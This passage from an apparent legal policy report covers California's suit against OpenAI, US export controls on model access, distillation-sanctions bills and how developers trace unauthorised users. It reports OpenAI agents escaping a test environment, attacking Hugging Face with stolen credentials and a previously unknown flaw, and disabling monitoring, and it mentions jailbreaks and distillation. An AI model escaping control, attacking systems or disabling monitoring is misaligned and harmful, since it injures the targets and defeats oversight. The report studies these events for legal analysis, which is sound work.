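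### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The case concerns OpenAI's own agents, not people who used its models without permission.

According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental models reached the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that, by OpenAI's account, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The state alleges that OpenAI:

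- deliberately removed or left out safeguards while training and testing models it knew to be dangerous;
- missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment;
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later; and
- misled the public by claiming that it tested models securely and monitored them closely.

The complaint also covers intrusions into code databases, websites and foreign government databases containing health information. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

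California makes two legal claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and is based on both the alleged intrusions and the safety claims. The second is that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the state raised the possibility of attacks on power grids, financial institutions and hospital systems.

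California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the maximum would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties by counting deceptive communications individually. If a court counted OpenAI's statements about safety the same way, the penalties for them could be much larger than those for the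 attacks.

OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the company as saying it would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. The published accounts report no ruling on either claim.

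### What would carry over to unauthorised users

The deception claim would be the easiest to apply to unauthorised use, because a false statement about safeguards can mislead the public whether the danger comes from the company's own agents or from outsiders. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state would need to show that the statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone had suffered a loss.

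The argument about missing safeguards would apply in part, because a developer that reduced a model's refusals and then neglected its access controls would resemble the company California describes. California also argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. That balance would be different for a restricted-access programme, which lets defenders repair software, and a court would have to weigh this benefit against the danger of a leak.

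The greatest difference is the developer's control. OpenAI ran the agents and designed the environment they escaped from, so California does not have to answer the argument that an outsider's independent crime caused the harm. In a case about unauthorised users, the state would need to show that the developer helped create the nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. Promoting a hazardous use is quite different from trying and failing to keep people out.

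California has also brought a case about misuse by others. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the California Attorney General's Office and San Francisco accuse the defendants of distributing code for 3D-printed guns and facilitating their unlawful manufacture. The state alleges that the defendants actively promoted the illegal use. A developer that sold access through resellers it knew were serving banned customers might fall into the same category, but one deceived by a forged identity document would not.

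A single incident like the one involving Mythos Preview would therefore give California a much weaker case than it has brought against OpenAI. Repeated leaks, combined with public assurances that access was secure, would give it a case considerably closer in strength to the OpenAI case.

### Whether a developer's warnings should count against it

California argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The hospital could use a developer's warning about a restricted model in the same way, since the warning would make it very hard for the developer to claim that it never imagined an attack.

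A warning mainly makes it easier to prove what the developer knew. It does not make harm more likely or more foreseeable. Courts ask what a reasonable company in the developer's position would have expected, and internal test results could prove that without any public statement. The strength of a warning as evidence also depends on its timing and detail. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". Because that statement came after the attack, it is weak evidence of what the company expected beforehand, but it would be strong evidence if there were a later attack. A general prediction that AI will help hackers proves less than a test showing that a particular model can break into hospital software.

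The Associated Press reported that California also cited OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents could disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Citing such disclosures could discourage candour, because a company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that it should publish less or test less. California's Evidence Code addresses a similar problem by generally preventing a victim from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, since defendants might otherwise hesitate to make them. No equivalent rule generally protects warnings that a company issues before an accident.

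However, developers also face legal risk if they don't disclose dangers. California accuses OpenAI of both withholding information and ignoring its own warnings, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. A developer that acted on a warning can also use it in its defence, as the reason it vetted users and monitored for misuse. The legal risk is greatest for a company that announces a serious danger and then does little about it, and it is hard to see why the law should protect that company. The effect on research is more worrying, because a developer can avoid creating evidence against itself by not testing its models for a danger at all.

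## Export controls and sanctions on access to models

California needs a court order to make OpenAI change how it operates, but the federal government can act much faster under export-control law. In June 2026, a government letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide the same day. No American authority has publicly come closer to ordering a developer to deny particular people access to a model. But the duty applied only to Anthropic, and it depended on users' nationality, not on whether the company had approved them. US sanctions proposals mostly concern foreign companies that copy American models, and none of the four test cases has to involve copying.

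### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports for national security or foreign policy reasons. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, excluding information that is already public. BIS puts sensitive items on a control list. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

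Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A chip designer in California may therefore need a licence before showing certain plans to a Chinese colleague in the same office. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. BIS used one in August 2022 to stop Nvidia selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence.

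An individual who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The government can impose a civil penalty without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the law, as a federal appeals court held in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum from $300,000 to $374,474 by 2025. The fixed sum matters for AI models because the transactions can be very small. If a foreign national's use of $20 of computing time were an unlawful export, the maximum civil penalty would still be $374,474. BIS can also bar an offender from exporting.

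### Why a hosted model fits these rules badly

The Act defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Someone in Paris who sends a prompt to a model in Virginia receives text, not the weights or the software that runs them. In Shevlane's terms, the developer has let them use the tool but withheld the information.

BIS long took a similar view of cloud computing. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that providing computing capacity is not subject to the regulations, because the provider ships or transmits nothing to the user. A company that needed a licence to sell a chip to a Chinese firm could therefore rent that firm time on the same chip in another country without one.

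The government could argue that some replies are controlled technology. The control list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", which covers many exploits, though it exempts exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to incidents. A reply explaining to a foreign user how to build such software might be a release of controlled technology. But this argument applies only to individual replies, so it gives no obvious reason to stop a foreign user from asking the same model for help with a website.

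### The control on model weights and its withdrawal

Export law suits model weights much better than it suits a model's replies, because someone can send a copy of the weights abroad. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also put model weights on the control list for the first time. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that SB 53 later adopted, and required a licence to send them to most of the world. It made exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. It also did not cover closed models less powerful than the most powerful model whose weights were already public.

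The control on model weights never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026, when a new rule on chips formally rescinded it. The regulations now apparently contain no control written specifically for model weights.

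Even if the government had enforced it, the control would not have covered unauthorised use like that in the Mythos Preview case, where no weights moved. It would have mattered to a thief who copied a model's weights, or to a developer that installed a restricted model on a foreign host's machines.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter the company received from the government on 12 June. Citing national security authorities, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It did not affect Anthropic's other models.

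Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Companies that sell access online normally know a customer's email address and payment card, but not their citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

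According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The government had given only verbal evidence of this. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed had led to the order. It said the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

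Anthropic complied but disagreed with the decision. It said that outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities). It added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so applying the government's standard to every developer would halt new releases. The company supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

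Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and its statement summarises the letter without reproducing it. The government may have known things it did not share. If the company's technical account is right, however, withdrawing Fable gave the public little protection, since anyone looking for those flaws could use a rival's model.

The statement does not identify the agency or the statute. An "is informed" letter is the closest match, because the order went to one company and took effect at once. Such letters usually require a licence for particular items going to particular users or uses, so a bar on every foreign national would be unusually broad. The government would also have to explain what Anthropic was exporting when a customer abroad read a reply. A different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), lets the president block transactions with foreigners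 during a declared emergency. But it exempts informational materials, which might include a model's written replies.

A court might have resolved this, and the company Legion LegalTech sued the United States over the shutdown. The lawsuit was difficult because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency. Challengers can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency acted entirely outside its statute.

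The suspension was temporary. In its statement, Anthropic said only that it was working to restore access, and named no conditions for ending the suspension. Later in the summer Anthropic was again planning to widen access to Mythos 5, so the government had presumably lifted or narrowed its order by then.

### Whom such an order can punish

The order, as Anthropic described it, applied to the company and imposed nothing on users. Anthropic would have risked a penalty if it had left the models running, but a French customer who logged in that evening would not have disobeyed any instruction. The order also did not distinguish between approved and unapproved people. It covered a vetted engineer at a British bank but not an American who had borrowed somebody's password. The American lost access only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

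Export law can still apply to people other than the exporter. The Act forbids anyone to cause or assist a violation, or to evade a restriction. Under BIS's regulations, a person who uses a password or similar information to release controlled technology or software, to themselves or to others, needs the same authorisation as an exporter. Anyone who hands over a password knowing that this will lead to such a release also needs authorisation. A foreign intruder who used a stolen key to copy controlled weights would clearly break that rule. An intruder who only sent prompts would argue that the system released no technology or software.

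If a court treated access itself as an export, the outcome in the test cases would depend on facts that have little to do with how the user got in. Suppose that an order like the June directive is in force:

- In the contractor case, a tester who knowingly lends access to a foreign friend helps to break the restriction. If the friend is American, export law does not apply.
- A foreign buyer of a stolen key could be liable for evading the order, but only if the buyer knew about it. The developer could say that it had released nothing and that a thief had taken the access.
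- A foreign company that poses as an American one to pass vetting gives prosecutors their best case, because the false identity is evidence of an intention to evade.
- An approved American analyst who exceeds the permitted purpose commits no export violation. A foreign analyst might, if BIS had licensed the access on condition that it was for defensive work.

The last possibility matters because, under *Van Buren*, American computer-crime law largely doesn't cover people who misuse access they were genuinely given. A licence condition could turn a user's private promise about how they will use a model into a duty the government can enforce, though only for foreign users.

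### NSTM-4 and the existing power to impose sanctions

Distillation by Chinese companies, rather than unauthorised use in general, has driven federal policy. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, addressed the subject in NSTM-4, a White House memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies dated 23 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract the abilities of American models on an industrial scale.

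According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memorandum commits the administration to share intelligence about distillation with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. It places no obligations on anyone outside the government. The State Department reportedly told American diplomats the day after the memorandum to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by the think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms to supplement the memorandum. Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model.

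The administration already has the power to do more. A 2015 executive order lets the Treasury freeze the American assets of foreigners responsible for serious theft of trade secrets by computer. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which Congress passed in 2022, authorises sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets that threatens the country's security or economy. A distiller could dispute that it took a trade secret, but the government can impose sanctions without first proving in court that it did.

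The Commerce Department can also put a company on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally cannot receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. Listing can deprive an AI company of chips, but it may not stop the company from using an American model over the internet, because BIS has not traditionally treated remote use as an export. Zhipu's history suggests listing is a weak deterrent to distillation. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 over its alleged support for China's military modernisation, yet Anthropic accuses the company of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026.

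The most recent additions concern chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six other companies in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed had been accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. No listing for distilling or misusing an American model appears to have become public by early December.

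### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main bill on the subject is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to none (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since.

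As introduced, the bill defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, train or improve another AI model. The extraction must also do at least one of the following:

1. get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
2. use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials; or
3. break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build another model.

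Investigators could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of requests, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

The State Department would have 180 days to identify foreign attackers and "fraudulent account network providers", the resellers who give users in places such as China access that a developer's terms prohibit. It would publish the attackers' names on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, and the president could block their property in the United States under IEEPA. The attacker would lose assets and business, and anyone who violated the block would face criminal and civil penalties. In practice, the violator is often a bank, supplier or cloud company that deals with the target.

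There are gaps even for distillation. The required vote on the Entity List covers offenders identified after the first assessment, so a company named only in the first one might escape a vote, though it could still face a block. A reseller in Vietnam that has no link to a country of concern and trains no models would probably escape too, because the assessment covers resellers among "entities of concern". The committee's amendments may have changed these details.

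The bill would do little about the four test cases. It does not apply to Americans, and it requires an intention to build or improve another model. A foreign buyer who uses a stolen key to attack a hospital has not carried out a model extraction attack, and neither have the hobbyists who built websites with Mythos Preview. The Congressional Budget Office expected the version approved in committee to expose very few additional people and entities to penalties (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). It estimated that this version would cost $35 million up to 2031, mostly for sharing information about threats and writing reports.

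### Private terms and thin evidence

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but objects that its definition relies too heavily on companies' terms of service. These private contracts vary between developers, change often, and can forbid conduct that endangers nobody. She would have the definition require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities, and would add explicit protection for academic research and legitimate security testing.

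The third branch of the definition could cover even a paying customer that deceives nobody. Suppose a German start-up buys access to a model in its own name, at full price, and trains a small customer-service program on the replies, although the developer's terms forbid this. Under the definition, it has carried out a model extraction attack. The bill labels any foreign attacker an "entity of concern", wherever it is based, so the president could block the start-up's American assets. He almost certainly would not, but the start-up would depend on his restraint. Because of pre-emption, an American court might even refuse to enforce the clause the start-up broke.

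Maldonado's second objection is that the government would probably rely on what AI companies tell it about their own competitors, and independent experts might never check the evidence. She wants a public summary of the grounds for each listing. The text gives her concern some support, since it forbids the State Department to publish a developer's confidential information on the list without permission and sets out no procedure for a company to contest its inclusion. Inferring purpose from request patterns adds to the risk of error.

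The sponsors do not seem to have answered these objections directly. Huizenga, quoted in PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, called extraction attacks the latest form of Chinese economic coercion and theft. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026), his co-sponsor argued that China steals models because it is behind in the AI race. FDD Action (2026), which endorses the bill, adds that distillation lets China get round chip controls. These arguments support acting against distillation but do not explain why it should be defined by reference to a contract.

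The bill partly answers this objection by calling training that follows a developer's terms a legitimate research method and excluding it from the definition of an attack. That protects people who have permission, but it lets each developer decide what to permit. Maldonado's narrower definition would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes, most of which allegedly involved fraudulent accounts, so the sponsors would lose little by accepting it.

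The bill's supporters have a better answer on evidence. Just Security points out that the government already bases sanctions and Entity List decisions on undisclosed records, often including classified intelligence. A published list and regular reports to Congress would make more of that reasoning public. The debate has so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted. The bill improves on current practice but does not meet Maldonado's request, because the reports may have classified annexes and the list need not explain each name.

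### Remote access and the defence bill

BIS has begun to move away from its old position on remote use, though so far only for chips. In mid-November 2026 it released a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also covers data centre operators that later start serving such customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the expected effective date.

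The rule could affect access to models indirectly. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule extends beyond the data centre's immediate customer to companies that train or provide models for firms in restricted countries. A developer that ran a model for a large Chinese client from a data centre in Malaysia might therefore cause licensing problems for the data centre. A few people using a borrowed password would use far too little computing power to cause such problems.

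WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in the November rule. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The same doubt applies more strongly to the June directive, since the November rule at least begins with the export of a physical chip. The table shows where the main proposals stood on 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position |
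|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Identify and list foreign distillers; allow sanctions | Approved in committee in April |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation | Introduced on 22 October; in committee |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of items under US jurisdiction | Passed the House in January; not law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese firms' remote use of them | Cleared for inclusion in the defence bill |

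The AI Cyber Defense Act, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks, but it would not punish anyone. The Remote Access Security Act could matter more for restricted models. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22. If BIS treated a hosted model as an item under American jurisdiction, the Act might give the agency clear authority over remote users, which it seems to lack now.

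Lawmakers may still enact some of these measures through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act and two other bills on chips and chip-making equipment, though the final text had not yet appeared. H.R. 8283 is neither mentioned in her report nor among the bills that Lau and colleagues name as candidates. The remote-access language she describes covers Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, not the use of American models.

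H.R. 8283 will lapse with the current Congress if it has not become law by early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Huizenga and Moolenaar would need Democratic support to revive it. The unanimous committee vote suggests that they could get that support.

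## Detecting, identifying and reaching the user

Sanctions, criminal charges and lawsuits all depend on somebody finding out who broke the rules. Even a valid charge or claim can lead to a penalty only if somebody notices the use, links the account to a person, preserves the evidence and decides to disclose it, and if a court has power over that person.

### Noticing the use

A developer that hosts its own model can record every request and look for unusual volume, timing or content. Anthropic has built systems to detect patterns typical of distillation. A single prompt asking for expert data analysis looks harmless, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

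Small-scale use, such as five friends building websites through a contractor's login, is harder to spot because it creates no such pattern. The Mythos Preview group had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and it is unclear from public accounts whether Anthropic had noticed by then.

An analyst who exceeds the permitted purpose can be hard to detect, because an authorised penetration test and a criminal attack can involve the same requests. To tell them apart, the developer would have to find out whether the owner of the target system had agreed to the test. A customer using a false identity is usually easiest to detect during the application, because once approved, the account may look like any other.

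Stolen credentials can be easier to detect, but detecting them may not reveal the thief. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) describes malware that copied saved passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in to a website. Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. It identified at least six families of malware but attributed the campaign only to a "bad actor", without publicly identifying anyone who could face a penalty.

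### Linking an account to a person

Investigators can combine several kinds of record, each of which has a weak point.

| Record | What it can show | Where the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Which account sent a request, when, and from which internet address | Several people share a credential, or a reseller forwards its customers' requests |
| Identity checks | Whose documents the applicant presented | The applicant used forged documents, or somebody else later used the account |
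| Vendor records | Which worker held a credential, and when that person was working | The vendor issued a shared login, or the worker let others in |
| Payment data | Who paid, and whether several accounts used the same card | The user paid a thief or reseller, or the access was free |

Together, these records can help identify users. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and that it used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers. It says that metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Such evidence might be enough for a sanctions decision, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular researcher sent or ordered the requests.

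Resellers make it much harder to identify the user. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The developer can identify the reseller's accounts, but only the reseller may know which customer sent a given prompt. Banning an account does little to help, because the network replaces it.

When people share a credential, the person who lent it is often the best source of evidence. In the contractor case, the logs identify the worker, who knows who the friends are. A vendor can ask the worker for their names, but if the worker refuses, it can do little more than dismiss them. A prosecutor can offer the worker a lighter charge in return for testimony.

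A developer can also sue unnamed defendants, as Microsoft did with Storm-2139, and ask the court for subpoenas to internet companies. Under the Stored Communications Act, a service such as Discord can give a private claimant a user's account details but generally not the content of messages. Prosecutors can get the content with a warrant. Bloomberg presumably knows who its Mythos source was. California law protects journalists from being held in contempt of court for refusing to name a source, but federal protection is weaker.

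### Preserving the evidence

The relevant records may be spread across a developer, a cloud host and a vendor, and each may delete its records on its own schedule. Federal investigators can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and can extend this by another 90. Before it sues, a private company can only ask others to keep their records, and a company outside the dispute usually has no duty to agree.

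Customers' privacy also limits what evidence survives. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a system combining automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. Businesses have good reasons to want this, since their prompts may contain trade secrets or patients' records. But if a monitoring system keeps an alert and discards the prompt that caused it, the defence can reasonably question the evidence of what the user requested.

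Stopping the use also conflicts with investigating it. Immediately closing an account prevents further harm, but warns the user and cuts off new evidence. Leaving it open may help identify the user, but would be hard to justify if the person seemed to be preparing an attack. Before closing the account, a developer can reduce the conflict by copying its logs and telling the vendor to do the same.

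### Whether the developer tells anyone

American law generally doesn't require victims to report crimes, and the frontier AI laws rarely require a report of unauthorised use that causes no known harm. But a company under investigation may not conceal a breach from the investigating authority. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was examining the company's security after an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 for their silence and did not tell the FTC. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the agency and concealing a felony, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have both received FTC demands about security incidents, so their executives could face the same risk.

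Outside an investigation, a developer has strong reasons to say nothing. Disclosure can worry customers, attract regulators and give a future claimant evidence that the company knew about a weakness. A lawsuit would also expose the company's security practices to the defendant's lawyers and would often cost more than it recovered.

There are also good reasons for a developer to close accounts and take no further action. Closing an account is quick, cheap and easy to reverse if the developer has made a mistake, and it doesn't require publicly accusing a named person on the basis of an internet address. An early announcement could also alert the suspects or direct others to a weakness that the vendor has not yet fixed. If a few strangers used a model to make websites, closing the account and fixing the vendor's system may be proportionate.

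However, this leaves the same person free to try another developer. Prosecuting one user may deter many others, but the developer that reports the user bears most of the burden while its competitors share the benefit. A developer may therefore have reason to stay silent even when enforcement would help the industry. Sharing information confidentially reduces this problem. Anthropic, for example, says it gives technical indicators of distillation to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

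Developers also have more reason to disclose some incidents than others. Anthropic described its Chinese competitors' alleged distillation in detail, but issued only a short public statement on the Mythos case, which raised questions about its own vendor's security. The difference may reflect the evidence in each case, but it would also fit a company protecting its interests.

In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, wrote to AI laboratories to ask about attempts to obtain their model weights. No reply appears to have become public by early December. An individual member of Congress cannot compel an answer, though a committee can by subpoena. Khanna's question concerned weights, so a laboratory could answer it fully without mentioning people who had only sent prompts.

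### The former OpenAI engineer

A criminal case that began in October 2026 shows how much easier enforcement is when the suspect is an employee near the court, although the case concerns alleged eavesdropping rather than unauthorised use of a model. In Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

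The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) adds that he allegedly left a bag elsewhere in the building, and that security staff found his wallet, identification and a second recorder in it.

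OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested Alfozan on 9 October, nine days after the discovery. OpenAI also dismissed him. He has pleaded not guilty.

Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports that prosecutors found hundreds of audio files on the suspect's computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that many of these discussed possible trade secrets. But the indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. That charge does not require the government to prove that he meant to benefit a competitor or a foreign state. In November, prosecutors said they were not aware of any evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release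 of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

Much of the argument over bail concerned whether Alfozan would flee the country. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. His lawyer replied that Alfozan had an American naturalisation interview in November. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, saying, "Once he leaves, there's no getting him back". On 24 November, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving the Northern District of California. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

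In an earlier case, described in the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, prosecutors accused Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah of passing private information about Twitter users to Saudi officials. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Alzabarah had left the United States before prosecutors charged him, flying out the day after Twitter confronted him about his access, according to the complaint. An employer that suspects an insider may therefore do better to contact investigators before it confronts the suspect.

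OpenAI knew Alfozan's name and controlled the building where the events allegedly took place. A developer investigating strangers on a private forum may have only a login that belongs to someone else. The worker who lent the login is much easier to trace than the strangers, because the vendor will normally have the worker's name, contract and bank details. Those records help less if the vendor hires testers abroad.

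### Crossing a border

Investigators can use mutual legal assistance to ask another country's authorities to collect evidence there, such as the name of the subscriber behind an internet address. These requests can take months, and the provider may have deleted the records by then. More than 70 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which provides for faster requests to preserve data, but China and Russia have not. An agreement between the United States and Britain lets each country's investigators send orders directly to providers in the other. It covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which excludes the basic offence of unauthorised access in both countries.

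Extradition is the surrender of a person to another country for trial or punishment. It normally requires a treaty, and the conduct must be a sufficiently serious crime in both countries. Under the 2003 agreement between the EU and the United States, the crime must carry a maximum sentence of more than one year. The CFAA's basic information offence carries at most one year, so a curious outsider in France or Spain who made a few websites with a restricted model would probably fall below the threshold. Someone who sold access would probably meet it.

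A suspect abroad may never face trial, even if the charge is serious and the foreign government is friendly. American prosecutors indicted Gary McKinnon, a British man, in 2002 for breaking into dozens of military and NASA computers. In 2012 the British government blocked his extradition because of the risk to his health, and British prosecutors then decided not to charge him. Many countries, including China, do not extradite their own citizens. A suspect may still be arrested while travelling, as Obrezko was in Thailand, so an indictment can restrict where a person goes even if it never leads to a trial.

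A developer may also be unable to collect on a civil judgment. If a defendant in Britain ignores an American lawsuit, the developer can win by default, but English courts generally refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against someone who was not in the foreign country when the case began and had not agreed to its court's jurisdiction.

Governments can avoid some of these obstacles by freezing a foreign company's American assets, but this can provoke retaliation. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. Beijing warned that it would answer any penalties with its own.

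### The expected sanction

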